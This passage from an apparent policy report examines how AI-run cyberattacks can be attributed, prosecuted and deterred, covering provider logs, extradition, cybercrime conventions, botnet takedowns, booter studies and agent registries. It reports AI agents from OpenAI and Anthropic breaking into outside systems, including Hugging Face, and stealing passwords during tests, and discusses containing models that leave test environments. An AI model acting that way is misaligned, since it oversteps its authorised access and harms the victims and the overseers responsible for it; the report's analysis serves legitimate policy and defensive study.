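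Agents tend to leave a lot of records. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on its systems from logs that the agents had left on an outside computing service, according to the timeline Schneier quotes. Logs also exposed the dental-clinic botnet and the break-ins at Mexican government agencies. An operator who doesn't understand everything his agent does is unlikely to know about every record it leaves. Unless he uses a stolen account or his own hardware, he also has to pay for a hosted model or rent powerful chips, which gives investigators another payment to trace.

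AI also helps investigators. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the attack logs in hours, which it thought would normally take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. Safety filters could block a police laboratory's work in the same way unless it arranges special access in advance.

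### Evidence from AI companies

A company that hosts a model may hold the operator's instructions, the model's replies, the payment details and the internet addresses he used. The instructions can identify him as well as show what he intended. An operator may reveal his name by asking an agent to fix his home router or write a cover letter from the same account he uses for hacking.

American investigators can usually get basic account details with a subpoena, but would normally seek a warrant for conversations. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. Police in other countries generally have to go through the US government, which can take many months, but Britain and Australia have agreements that let their police ask American companies directly.

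In October 2025, Forbes reported what it described as the first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data. The suspect, accused of running child-abuse websites, had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts, so investigators asked OpenAI who had typed them. Police who found AI-written malware on a victim's server could similarly ask an AI company which user had generated it. But unless they knew roughly when the attacker had used the service, the company might have to search millions of people's private conversations to find him.

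These records may also be gone by the time investigators ask for them. AI companies delete many conversations after a set period, and some business customers arrange for the provider to keep none. American investigators can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they apply for a warrant. But they have to know which provider to ask, and on 16 July Hugging Face didn't know whether its attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one.

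If the attacker runs an open-weight model privately, its developer has no logs to hand over, so investigators have to rely on the older methods. If the attacker uses a stolen account, as the French-speaking hacktivist did, the provider has logs, but they are under the account owner's name.

### How Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible. It found out on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended.

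While investigating an alert about its own network, OpenAI found that its agents had been storing tools and stolen passwords in an account at another company's storage service. OpenAI's security staff preserved the files, found Hugging Face logins among them, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the logins because of the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Until that exchange, OpenAI had not realised that its test was connected to the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

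A week is fast, but it is weak evidence of how quickly police could identify a criminal, because OpenAI had logs of what its agents did, contacted the victim itself and publicly admitted responsibility the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. If the operator had been a criminal, investigators would probably have started with the storage account. It belonged to an ordinary user whose password the agents had found on the internet, so the account records alone would have led to the wrong person.

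Some victims never start looking. The break-ins by Anthropic's models came to light only because the company checked its own records.

### When a country can prosecute an attack from abroad

Countries normally prosecute crimes committed on their own territory, and a cross-border hack takes place in at least two countries. In *United States v. Ivanov* (2001), Aleksey Ivanov, who had broken into an American company's computers from Russia, argued that American law didn't apply to what he did there. A federal court in Connecticut disagreed, because the computers and the harm were in the United States. British law similarly covers an attack if either the attacker or the target computer is in Britain. Many countries can also prosecute their own citizens for hacking abroad.

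Using an AI agent doesn't much change which countries can prosecute an attacker. If a man in Brazil uses a model hosted in Virginia to attack a bank in Germany, Germany can prosecute him because the bank is there, and Brazil can because he is in Brazil. The United States may also have jurisdiction if the agent's commands passed through American computers.

A country that has the right to prosecute someone can't send its police to arrest him in another country. It has to ask that country to extradite him, usually under a treaty. Most treaties require dual criminality, which means the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Some countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. Russia's constitution forbids it, and Russia has no extradition treaty with the United States. The FBI caught the Russian hacker Alexey Ivanov only by inviting him to a fake job interview in Seattle.

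Dual criminality rarely prevents extradition for a deliberate break-in, which is a crime almost everywhere, but it could for an autonomous intrusion. Suppose Congress makes it a crime to deploy an agent recklessly, as Senators Hawley and Murphy want. A foreign manager who recklessly deployed an agent that broke into an American hospital's network would be guilty under American law, but his own country might refuse to extradite him if it punishes only intentional hacking.

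### What the Budapest and UN conventions require

The United States is a member of the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention. By August 2026, 82 countries had joined, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Members must criminalize intentional hacking. They must also give investigators the power to have data preserved quickly, demand records from service providers, search computers and monitor traffic in real time. Each member must run a contact point that answers urgent requests at any hour.

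The convention can also serve as an extradition treaty between members that don't have one. A member that refuses to extradite its own citizen must, if asked, refer the case to its own prosecutors. But members can refuse to help if they consider the offence political or think cooperating would harm their sovereignty or security.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains similar duties. It goes further on electronic evidence, which members would share for any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. This could help an investigator who needs an AI company's logs for a fraud or blackmail case. Human rights groups are worried because some governments punish criticism with sentences that long, and a person's conversations with an AI model can reveal a lot about their politics.

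The UN convention isn't in force. It needs 40 ratifications and had three by 4 December 2026, although 96 countries had signed it, as Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported. The United States had not signed. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The members' future conference doesn't have agreed rules either. Negotiators failed to settle them in January 2026, mainly because they disagreed over the role of outside groups, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

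Even members will have different duties. Azerbaijan has declared that it will treat unauthorised access as a crime only if the intruder gets past a security measure and has a dishonest purpose, so it might have no offence to match an American charge of taking over cameras that had no password. Vietnam will use the convention for extradition only with countries that do the same.

### States that shelter or employ hackers

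Russia helped draft the Budapest Convention but never signed it, and says the convention infringes its sovereignty. Russia later proposed the UN convention, signed it in October 2025, and plans to send it to parliament for ratification by the end of 2026, with reservations it has not published, Meduza reports. Yet Russia is the best-known refuge for cybercriminals. The Cipher Brief's *The UN Cybercrime Convention Is Digital Solidarity’s First Real Test* describes a government that routinely fails to help foreign police and often tolerates or even directs the criminals.

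American prosecutors allege a closer relationship between the Russian government and two hacking groups, CARR and NoName. MCAC's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking* summarises the indictments, which accuse the government of funding both groups. CARR allegedly spent some of the money on DDoS-for-hire services. An organisation created by Russian presidential order in 2018 allegedly helped run NoName and write its attack software. One defendant, Dubranova, pleaded not guilty in both cases.

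Neither convention solves this problem well. If Russia joined the UN convention and refused to extradite a hacker because he was Russian, it would have to refer the case to its own prosecutors, who would then decide whether to charge a man who may work for the same government. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* considers whether other members could take Russia to the International Court of Justice for violating the treaty. But countries can opt out of the provision allowing such cases when they join, and all three that have ratified the treaty so far have done so. A ruling against Russia would bind the state but wouldn't put the hacker on trial.

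Operator liability is weakest when a government wants the attacks to continue, because it can protect the attackers indefinitely as long as they stay in the country. Most other obstacles to prosecution can be overcome with more money, better laws or patient detective work. AI could make a government's protection more valuable, because a small group in a safe country can now attack far more targets than before.

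### Two Russian cases from 2026

Two American cases that became public within seven weeks of each other show how much depends on where a suspect is. In one, Aktulaev is accused of sending malicious Excel files through a freelance-work website. The other concerns "bulletproof hosting", which means renting servers to criminals and helping them avoid the police. The Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* names the defendants as Alexander Volosovik, Kirill Zatolokin, Yulia Pankova and the companies Medialand and ML.Cloud.

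| | Phishing case | Bulletproof-hosting case |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged crime | Sent malware to about 80,000 people from some 255 fake accounts, 2016–17 | Rented servers to criminals who attacked 42 victims in 21 states, causing more than $62 million in losses |
| Main charges | Conspiracy to commit wire fraud, damage to at least ten computers, unauthorised access, aggravated identity theft | Conspiracy to commit and aid computer fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy to launder money |
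| Indictment | June 2021, kept secret until August 2026 | December 2024, kept secret until July 2026 |
| Where the defendants are | In US federal custody | Based in St Petersburg; prosecutors announced no arrests |
| Latest known step | Status hearing set for 5 October 2026 | A reward of up to $10 million for information, on top of sanctions from November 2025 |

Reports have exaggerated the size of the phishing case. Greig wrote in *Russian national facing 20 years for malware campaign that infected 80,000 freelancers* that the malware infected more than 80,000 people's devices. The prosecutors' statement puts the number of users targeted at roughly 80,000 and mentions only "thousands" of infected computers. The 20 years in Greig's title is the maximum for the wire-fraud conspiracy alone. Each count of identity theft would add two years to any other sentence.

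Aktulaev's case went well for the prosecutors but still took a long time. They charged him on 1 June 2021, about five years after the campaign allegedly began. Five years is the usual time limit for charging federal crimes. Once they had indicted him, they could wait for him to travel. Cypriot police arrested him in May 2025, and he fought extradition up to the Cyprus Supreme Court. He arrived in the United States on 28 August 2026 and appeared in court three days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Man Extradited Over Malware Campaign Targeting Freelancers*.

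If he had used a hosted AI model in 2016, the provider might well have deleted his conversations before anyone knew to ask for them. His case also shows that a suspect loses the protection of a safe country when he leaves it.

The hosting case took seven years to investigate, according to the Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals Indicted for International Cybercrimes*. Some of Medialand's servers were in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, where police can get warrants, but the three defendants were in Russia. American courts can't begin a criminal trial of someone who has never appeared, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Crosby v. United States* (1993), so the case may stay open for the rest of their lives. By making the charges public, prosecutors also gave up the chance to arrest them by surprise at a foreign airport, though the sanctions had probably warned them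 already.

When the Justice Department announced the indictment of Rustam Gallyamov, the alleged leader of the group behind the Qakbot malware, it said he was believed to be in Russia and was not in custody. Prosecutors sought to confiscate more than $24 million in cryptocurrency that they had seized from him, since a court can confiscate property within its reach even when it cannot reach the owner.

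### How often cybercrime leads to an arrest

The best-known American estimate of how often cybercrime leads to an arrest dates from 2018, when the think tank Third Way calculated a rate of about 0.3% for incidents reported to the FBI. Third Way suggested that the true rate might be nearer to 0.05%, because many victims never report the crime.

The Justice Department says its specialist computer-crime section has convicted more than 180 cyber and intellectual-property criminals since 2020 and won court orders for the return of over $350 million to victims. Official figures put Americans' reported cybercrime losses at more than $20 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before.

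Comparing the section's convictions with complaints to the FBI gives a nearly meaningless conviction rate. The section averages about 28 convictions a year, and the FBI received roughly 860,000 complaints in 2024, which works out at one conviction for about every 30,000 complaints. But federal prosecutors' offices around the country and state prosecutors convict many other people, and some of the 180 were selling pirated goods, not hacking. Most of the complaints were about things other than break-ins, such as fake investments and romance scams, and only a little over 3,000 concerned ransomware. Cases also take years, so this year's convictions mostly relate to much older complaints.

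A more basic problem, which also affects Third Way's estimate, is that one person can commit many crimes. If Foltz were the only person convicted over Rapper Bot, the rate would be one conviction per 370,000 attacks, even though prosecutors had caught the man who ran the botnet.

An attacker cares about his chance of being caught at some point. If each attack carries a probability p of arrest, and he carries out n attacks, that chance is:

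1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Third Way's estimate of a 0.3% chance of arrest per attack, an operator who launches 100 attacks has about a 26% chance of being arrested at least once. This calculation assumes that every attack carries the same risk, independent of the others. In reality, the risk may be much higher for a careless teenager in Ohio and close to zero for a careful professional in St Petersburg.

AI agents will probably make the published rates look worse. If agents let each operator attack ten times as many victims, and police keep catching the same share of operators, arrests per incident will fall by about 90%. The share of active attackers that police catch each year, broken down by country, would be a more useful measure, but nobody can calculate it reliably because nobody knows how many attackers there are.

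### Registering AI agents

Several of these problems would be easier to solve if every AI agent carried proof of who was responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to provide that proof. According to the paper, existing technical standards can establish that an agent has permission to use a system, but not which person is legally responsible for the agent. The paper calls this the legal attribution gap.

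Under their proposal, an independent registry would link each agent to one or more identified people or companies. Each agent would also be tied cryptographically to a set of legal terms, which software would check each time the agent acted. An agent's authority could be withdrawn, and organisations would be encouraged to admit only registered agents to their systems.

Registration would help most when a law-abiding company makes a mistake. If a company's security agent accidentally entered a supplier's network, the supplier could look up the agent's registration and know within minutes whom to call and, if necessary, sue. Registration could also help with disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity over unlabelled traffic from a shopping assistant.

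Registering agents would have helped less at Hugging Face. A rule about which agents may log in doesn't stop one that enters through a software flaw, as OpenAI's agents did. A registered identity would have been useful only if the agents had been unable to hide it. Once a large laboratory has admitted to an incident, it is also usually not hard to find out who owns the agents. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged incidents. The state did not need a registry to name the defendant.

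Criminals would not register. Bandcampro was already risking prison for breaking into a clinic, so a further penalty for using an unregistered agent would hardly have worried him. He could have run an open-weight model on his own computer, stolen a registered agent's credentials, or sent his agent's traffic through an infected home computer to make it look like the owner's web browsing. Stolen credentials might even make the operator harder to identify, because investigators would start with official-looking proof that somebody else was responsible. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits and warn about unregistered agents that can copy themselves.

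Supporters could reply that number plates are useful even though bank robbers avoid using their own, because police can stop a car that has none. Likewise, if nearly all honest agents were registered, a company could block the rest, and prosecutors could charge someone for running an unregistered agent without having to prove a break-in. But a missing plate is easy to see, while a website often can't tell whether a visitor is an agent or a person. The offence would also apply to students and hobbyists who run a small agent at home and have never heard of the registry.

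A compulsory registry would itself regulate the technology. It would also be a valuable target for hackers and create a record of who uses AI for what, which some governments would want. A narrower scheme would avoid much of this by covering only businesses whose agents work inside other organisations' systems. Most of these businesses would comply because they have reputations and assets to protect, and their mistakes are the easiest to trace through registration.

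## Takedowns, arrests and whether they deter attacks

Police can take a botnet away from its operator even if they can't arrest or identify him. The hijacked devices are useless to him once they stop receiving his commands. Investigators call an operation that cuts off these commands a takedown. In the United States, a takedown usually requires a court's permission, which can be granted without a defendant present.

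It is harder to tell whether takedowns and arrests discourage people from attacking again. Researchers have studied this most closely for denial-of-service attacks, because outsiders can count them.

### Shutting down a botnet without its operator

Most infected devices find their command server through a domain name. The operator can point the name at a new server, so losing one does him little harm. If the police take over the name, they can point it at their own computer. The devices then connect to that computer, and the police can record their addresses and warn the owners. This redirection is usually called sinkholing (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

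| Legal tool | Who uses it | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure warrant | Federal investigators | Taking over domain names and servers used in a crime | Foreign registries and hosting companies don't have to obey |
| Warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) | Federal investigators | Remotely searching infected devices in many places and copying or seizing data on them | Covers only the CFAA's damage offences, with damaged computers in at least five court districts |
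| Injunction under 18 U.S.C. 1345 | Federal prosecutors | Orders that make domain registries block or redirect traffic | Covers fraud and a few other offences, but not hacking as such |
| Civil lawsuit | A company that the botnet harms | Similar orders to registries | The company needs a legal claim of its own |

American federal judges could once approve most searches only within their own district, one of 94. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), prosecutors complained in 2013 that they could not coordinate 94 simultaneous warrants. The Justice Department warned that botnets might become "too big to investigate". Since 2016, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge approve a remote search of damaged computers across the country. Investigators must still show probable cause, roughly a fair probability that they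 will find evidence of a crime or something used to commit one.

These warrants let agents enter devices whose owners have done nothing wrong. The agents must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, often through internet providers or a notice on the FBI's website, but a judge can let them wait up to 30 days to avoid warning the operator. In one case, prosecutors alleged that Russian military intelligence ran a botnet called Cyclops Blink through an upper tier of hijacked devices, which passed orders to thousands of others. The government kept the intrusion small by disabling the upper tier without entering the devices below it.

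Some botnets have no central server to seize. The infected computers in the Kelihos botnet passed instructions to one another, so agents got warrants to feed them new routing information that sent their traffic to a dead end. In August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike used a similar method against Sality, which had infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years. Each infected machine kept a list of others to contact, and CrowdStrike corrupted the lists. The operator lost control of more than 15,000 computers but remained free. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reported that officials did not name anyone behind the botnet.

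Rule 41 doesn't depend on who or what wrote the malicious program, so it covers a botnet that an AI agent built. It is less useful against the agent itself if the operator runs it on a lawfully rented server, because nobody has damaged that server. Investigators would then need an ordinary warrant for the hosting company, or a foreign government's help.

Injunctions under section 1345 are quicker in some ways, because a judge can order registries to act before anyone is tried. Prosecutors used such orders against Coreflood in 2011 and Gameover Zeus in 2014. In the Coreflood case, the Justice Department promised to tell owners of infected computers how to opt out and keep the malware.

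Both botnets stole money, so prosecutors could call their operation fraud. Running a botnet that only floods websites may not be fraud. The Justice Department asked Congress to extend the section to hacking that affects at least 100 computers, and a 2021 bill contained a similar change. But according to PolicyRisk's summary, the current text still covers only fraud, banking crimes and health-care offences. If an AI agent steals source code and its operator demands money to keep it private, that might also fall outside the section.

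Companies can go to court themselves. In 2020 Microsoft won an order against the Trickbot botnet using the CFAA, intellectual property law and several torts. Google sued two Russians over the Glupteba botnet in 2021, and unnamed defendants over a network of infected television boxes in 2025. Defendants in these cases rarely appear, but the company doesn't need them to, because it mainly wants an order addressed to domain registries.

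Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) describes one of the largest of these cases. Criminals rented Lumma to steal passwords, and Microsoft had found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers in two months. A federal court in Georgia let the company seize or block about 2,300 domains, while the Justice Department seized the central command system. But Trend Micro saw Lumma's operators rebuilding within weeks, and by July they were targeting as many accounts belonging to Trend Micro's customers as before. *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption* (Paganini, 2026) reported another surge the following February.

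Even a temporary takedown can spare some victims serious harm. In November 2026, agents removed the Gootloader malware from over 100 servers and seized the American domains that controlled it. Its operators sold ransomware gangs access to infected computers. According to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), attacks that used it had cost 44 American victims about $28.8 million, an average of roughly $650,000 each. If the operators need two months to rebuild, the takedown may save several businesses from losses of that size.

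### What happened to Aisuru

American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted Aisuru and three other botnets on 19 March 2026. *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?*, by the security company Bitsight, is based on commands the company intercepted from February to June, so it shows what the operators did before and after the disruption.

| Period in 2026 | Attack commands | What the operators were doing |
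|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the takedown | About 1,559 a day | Rotating through many command servers |
| 19 March | Fell from 686 to zero overnight | Losing their servers |
| Late March to mid-April | None recorded | Trying 123 new server addresses in a single week |
| From 15 April | About 521 a day, with outages lasting days | Relying on roughly one server at a time |
| Late June and early July | None recorded by the time Bitsight wrote | Installing software to rent out devices as relays for other people's traffic |

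The botnet's operators resumed sending commands at a third of the former rate, and the botnet never fully recovered while Bitsight was watching. Bitsight could see it again only after finding a new version of the malware, so the activity may have resumed a little before 15 April. Still, this was a good result for a takedown. At the earlier rate, the operators would have sent about 40,000 commands during the 27 days in which Bitsight recorded none.

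The operators also adapted to it with new relay software that looks up its command servers in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, which no domain registrar can suspend. Police can still seize the servers listed there, but the operators can then change the list. After a Russian registrar suspended one of Aisuru's domains, the botnet sent 215 attack commands against a provider in the same corporate group, possibly in retaliation. Bitsight noted only the timing, but registrars may be slower to cooperate if they expect to be attacked for it.

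Kimwolf, another of the four botnets, survived both the takedown and the arrest of its alleged operator in Ottawa. On 7 July, seven weeks after the arrest, Bitsight found it spreading the same relay software, so somebody else evidently still had control. In March, sources had told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany.

It is less clear whether the operation made the internet as a whole safer. Cloudflare (2026), which shields websites from floods of traffic, blocked about 130 attacks larger than one terabit per second in the first quarter of the year and 805 in the second, immediately after the takedown. It blocked 251 in the following quarter, and Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the fall may reflect the action against the four botnets. That doesn't explain the sixfold rise just after the takedown, and 251 is still nearly twice the number before it.

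Competition between criminals may explain part of the rise. The day before the takedown, researchers at Nokia described a new botnet that was infecting tens of thousands of Android television boxes and deleting rivals' malware from them, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026). Seizing a command server leaves the devices it controlled as easy to hijack as before, and removes a competitor who might have defended them from other criminals.

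A fall in the number of botnet command servers also need not mean fewer attacks. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) found 30% fewer of these servers than in the previous period, but Aisuru's operators were sending hundreds of commands a day from a single server.

### When an attack pays

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that a person commits a crime when it pays better than obeying the law. In the simplest version, an attack pays if

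g > p × c

where g is the expected gain, p is the chance of punishment and c is what punishment would cost the attacker, including lost earnings and the value he puts on his freedom.

In a hypothetical example, an operator earns $50,000 from one campaign, faces a 1% chance of arrest, and would lose the equivalent of $2 million if arrested. His expected penalty is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000, which is less than he earns, so the campaign is still profitable on average.

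If each campaign carries an independent 1% risk of arrest, his chance of at least one arrest over fifty campaigns is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. That risk would frighten many people, but the expected penalty is about $0.8 million, while he would earn $2.5 million from the campaigns.

Those figures slightly overstate the operator's earnings, because an arrest would stop him before he finished all fifty campaigns. Allowing for that, he can expect to run about 39 campaigns and earn just under $2 million, which is still far more than the expected penalty. Even if a court also confiscated everything he had earned, he would still gain about $0.7 million on average.

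To make each campaign unprofitable, the police would have to raise the chance of arrest from 1% to more than 2.5%, or the courts would have to raise the cost of punishment above $5 million. The two changes have the same effect in the formula, but the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded from a review of the research that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence. A prison term that may begin nine years after the crime, as it might for the Russian accused of targeting freelancers, probably does little to deter a 20-year-old.

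Takedowns can help even when nobody goes to prison, because they reduce what attackers earn. If frequent seizures cut the average campaign's earnings to $25,000, a 1.25% chance of arrest would make such a campaign unprofitable. Police who can't arrest more people can therefore make each arrest a stronger deterrent by interrupting more campaigns.

The risks of being caught for separate campaigns are unlikely to be independent. If an operator once paid for a server from his own PayPal account, that payment could link him to everything he does from that server. In the extreme case, whether he is caught depends entirely on one such mistake, so fifty campaigns carry the same 1% risk as one. But police prioritize prolific attackers, so the fiftieth campaign may be much riskier than the first.

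An average arrest rate also hides differences between countries. Suppose half of all operators live where no police force will arrest them, and the other half face a 2% risk of arrest per campaign. The average is still 1%, but over fifty campaigns each operator in the second group has a 64% chance of arrest, while those in the first group have none. Longer prison sentences would affect only the second group.

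### How AI changes the calculation

AI may weaken deterrence most by lowering the cost of an attack, which the example above ignored. Suppose the $50,000 campaign used to require $35,000 in wages for programmers and other helpers. The profit was $15,000, less than the expected penalty of $20,000, so a rational operator would not have attacked. If an AI agent does the same work for $5,000, the profit rises to $45,000 while the expected penalty stays the same, so the attack becomes worthwhile. To deter the operator, the police would now need to catch him more than twice as often.

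AI also lets one person run more campaigns. If our operator could run 500, and each still carried an independent 1% risk, he would almost certainly go to prison. But if the police arrest only the same share of operators as before, his risk falls to about 0.1% per campaign. His chance of arrest over his career is still 39%, but he could earn up to $25 million instead of $2.5 million.

Attackers would probably gain less from each campaign, because stolen data gets cheaper when more people sell it, and companies that suffer repeated attacks spend more on security. But AI could also increase the gain by helping attackers find the most valuable files or negotiate a ransom in the victim's own language. Nobody has good enough data to tell which effect is larger.

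AI could raise or lower the chance of arrest. Agents and hosted models leave records that can help the police, but an operator who replaces accomplices with software has fewer people who might boast, quarrel over money or testify against him. People who need AI to attack a company may also be worse at hiding than professionals, and so easier to catch.

AI has less effect on the severity of punishment, unless courts go along with the American plan to seek longer sentences for crimes committed with AI. Long sentences do little to deter attackers who aren't after money or don't expect to face a court, such as intelligence officers.

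Marginal deterrence is another problem. If the punishment for a small attack is nearly as heavy as for a large one, someone who has decided to attack has little reason to keep the attack small. Hui, Kim and Wang (2013), in *Marginal deterrence in the enforcement of law*, considered requiring stronger proof for a conviction as one remedy, but found that this would also increase offences. With an AI agent, expanding an attack from one company to forty may take only a single sentence in the instructions, so penalties that rise with the number of victims matter more.

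### What happened when countries joined the Budapest Convention

The formula assumes that attackers respond to risk. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) provides the best international evidence that they do. It covers denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008, when only some countries were starting to enforce the Budapest Convention. The attackers had forged the source addresses of their traffic, so the records show which countries they attacked but not where the attackers were.

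Enforcing the convention was associated with nearly 12% fewer attacks, according to a summary from Singapore Management University. There was no reduction in countries that would not fully cooperate with foreign police. The formula predicts this, because a law against hacking adds little to a foreign attacker's risk if the victim's government won't help pursue him across borders.

According to a summary from HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where Hui worked, the convention displaced some attacks to countries that had not signed it. Attacks therefore fell less worldwide than among members, and each new signature may have slightly increased attacks on the countries still outside.

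Countries didn't join at random, which limits how much the study can prove. A government that ratifies a cybercrime treaty may also be training police and improving its networks, and either could reduce attacks. The data are also nearly twenty years old. Flooding a website generally took some technical skill then, but a teenager can now rent an attack for a few tens of dollars a month.

### What happened when police closed attack-for-hire sites

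Websites that rent out such attacks call themselves "booters" or "stressers". A booter overwhelms a victim by sending many servers small requests that appear to come from the victim, and the servers send back much larger replies. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues tested whether police action against booters reduced attacks. They set up honeypots, decoy machines that look like servers an attacker can misuse in this way. Each forged request that reaches a honeypot identifies the victim.

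*Booting the booters* used five years of data from the researchers' honeypots (a median of 65, run since 2014) and from the attack totals that booters published about themselves. The researchers fitted a negative binomial regression, a statistical model for counts that vary widely, which used the trend and the season to estimate how many attacks to expect each week. They then looked for falls below that level after each intervention.

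Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. Closing a single booter was followed by a significant but short reduction in attacks. Wider disruption reduced them for longer. In 2016, the website Hack Forums closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks fell for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the seizure of several sites, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

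In one of the cheapest interventions, which involved no arrests, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling people who looked for booters that using one was illegal. While the adverts ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing, but attacks on American targets kept rising. The comparison is useful because the two countries had followed similar trends until then, though something else in Britain could have caused the difference.

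Collier and colleagues also recommended that police target the people who manage booters' servers. These people have moderate technical skill and do tedious, low-status work, so an operator may struggle to replace them.

Later operations were larger, but their effects didn't last as long. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and Kristoff, 2025) examined an international campaign that seized booter websites in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. The study used millions of attack records from several sources, web traffic data, visits to the seized sites, and conversations on criminal forums and Telegram. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, depending on the data. The second had almost no effect, and no reduction lasted more than about six weeks.

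After those six weeks, some measures of attack volume were higher than before the first wave, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*. Two major booters survived both waves. Police also ran fake booters, partly to make customers wonder whether the next site they paid would belong to the police. This doubt could last longer than the effects of a seizure, but it is hard to measure because customers who are deterred leave no record.

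Because the campaign was worldwide, there were no unaffected countries to compare with, so the estimates depend on predicting what would have happened without it. That is difficult because denial-of-service attacks rise and fall for many other reasons, including wars and school holidays. The effect was short in all the data sources, so that finding is more reliable than the exact percentage.

Police have kept using the same methods. A 2026 operation across 21 countries targeted over 75,000 users of these services, took down 53 domains and led to four arrests. Cloudflare saw attack traffic fall after April and thought the operation might be one reason. In September the Justice Department seized two more domains, from a service called NightmareStresser (Fadilpašić, 2026, *NightmareStresser group responsible for thousands of DDOS attacks has domains seized*). Yet Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million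 attacks on networks from July to September, about three times as many as a year earlier, and most were the short, small attacks typical of booters. These figures are one company's count of its own traffic, not a controlled study, but they show no sign of a lasting reduction.

### Which results apply to attacks run by AI

Takedowns will probably disrupt AI-run attacks only briefly too, and recovery may be even faster. Booter operators needed weeks to recover partly because people had to rent servers, move software and fix what broke. Bandcampro's agent replaced his command server in minutes, although that was a planned move of a tiny botnet, not a recovery from a surprise seizure. The agent did the kind of tedious work that Collier and colleagues hoped would be hard to replace. Arresting server managers will achieve much less if operators no longer need them.

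Hui and colleagues' findings about cooperation should apply more readily to AI-driven attacks. An operator can tell an agent to avoid countries whose police are effective, just as Russian-speaking gangs have long programmed their malware to skip Russian computers. An agent could also check thousands of potential victims against a list of those countries at almost no cost, so attacks might shift away from them more precisely.

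The effect of warnings is harder to predict. Many booter customers are young, and some don't realise they are breaking the law. An advert won't deter professional extortionists, who already know they are. But AI also attracts beginners, such as the Japanese man who made ransomware because he thought AI would let him do anything. People like him may be as easy to discourage as booter customers, especially if they see the warning while they are still asking how to start.

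Attackers who rely on hosted AI models also give investigators something new to cut off. SecurityWeek has described a Windows botnet that uses xAI's Grok to choose among preset actions for staying on infected machines. xAI could stop that part of the botnet by closing an account, without a warrant or a seized domain. But the operator could open another account, steal one or switch to an open-weight model. No published study has measured how long a closure keeps attackers away.

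Researchers would find it hard to repeat the booter studies for other AI-run crimes. A honeypot can record a flood of traffic aimed at someone else, but not an agent copying files from a company that never notices. Victims often keep quiet about extortion, and an investigator who finds a break-in may not be able to tell whether AI was involved. AI companies have some of the missing data, since they know when they closed an account and sometimes what its owner had been attacking. If they shared those records, researchers could test whether an arrest or a takedown is followed by fewer attempts, at least among attackers who use their services.

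## What rules on AI models add, and what they cost

Police can seize a command server without a trial, but only after someone has noticed the attack. Rules on AI models apply earlier, so they can sometimes help where a prosecution would fail. Lawmakers have adopted or proposed four main kinds of rules.

| Rule | Weakness in liability that it addresses | Who must comply | How an attacker could avoid it |
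|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and containment duties | Nobody at a laboratory intended the break-in | Developers of the most capable models | Use a model whose developer ignores the rule |
| Limits on access | The attacker lives where no court can reach him | Companies that host models, and their customers | Steal an approved account or run an open-weight model |
| Shutdown orders | A trial comes long after the damage | Companies that host models | Run a copy on his own hardware |
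| Incident reports and records | Nobody knows who the operator is | Mainly developers and hosts | Use somebody else's account or delete his own logs |

### Testing and containment duties

A containment duty requires a laboratory to keep its models inside the test environment and to notice if they get out. The laboratory can break this duty even if no one intended a hack, so a regulator can act where the lack of intent stops prosecutors from charging OpenAI under the CFAA.

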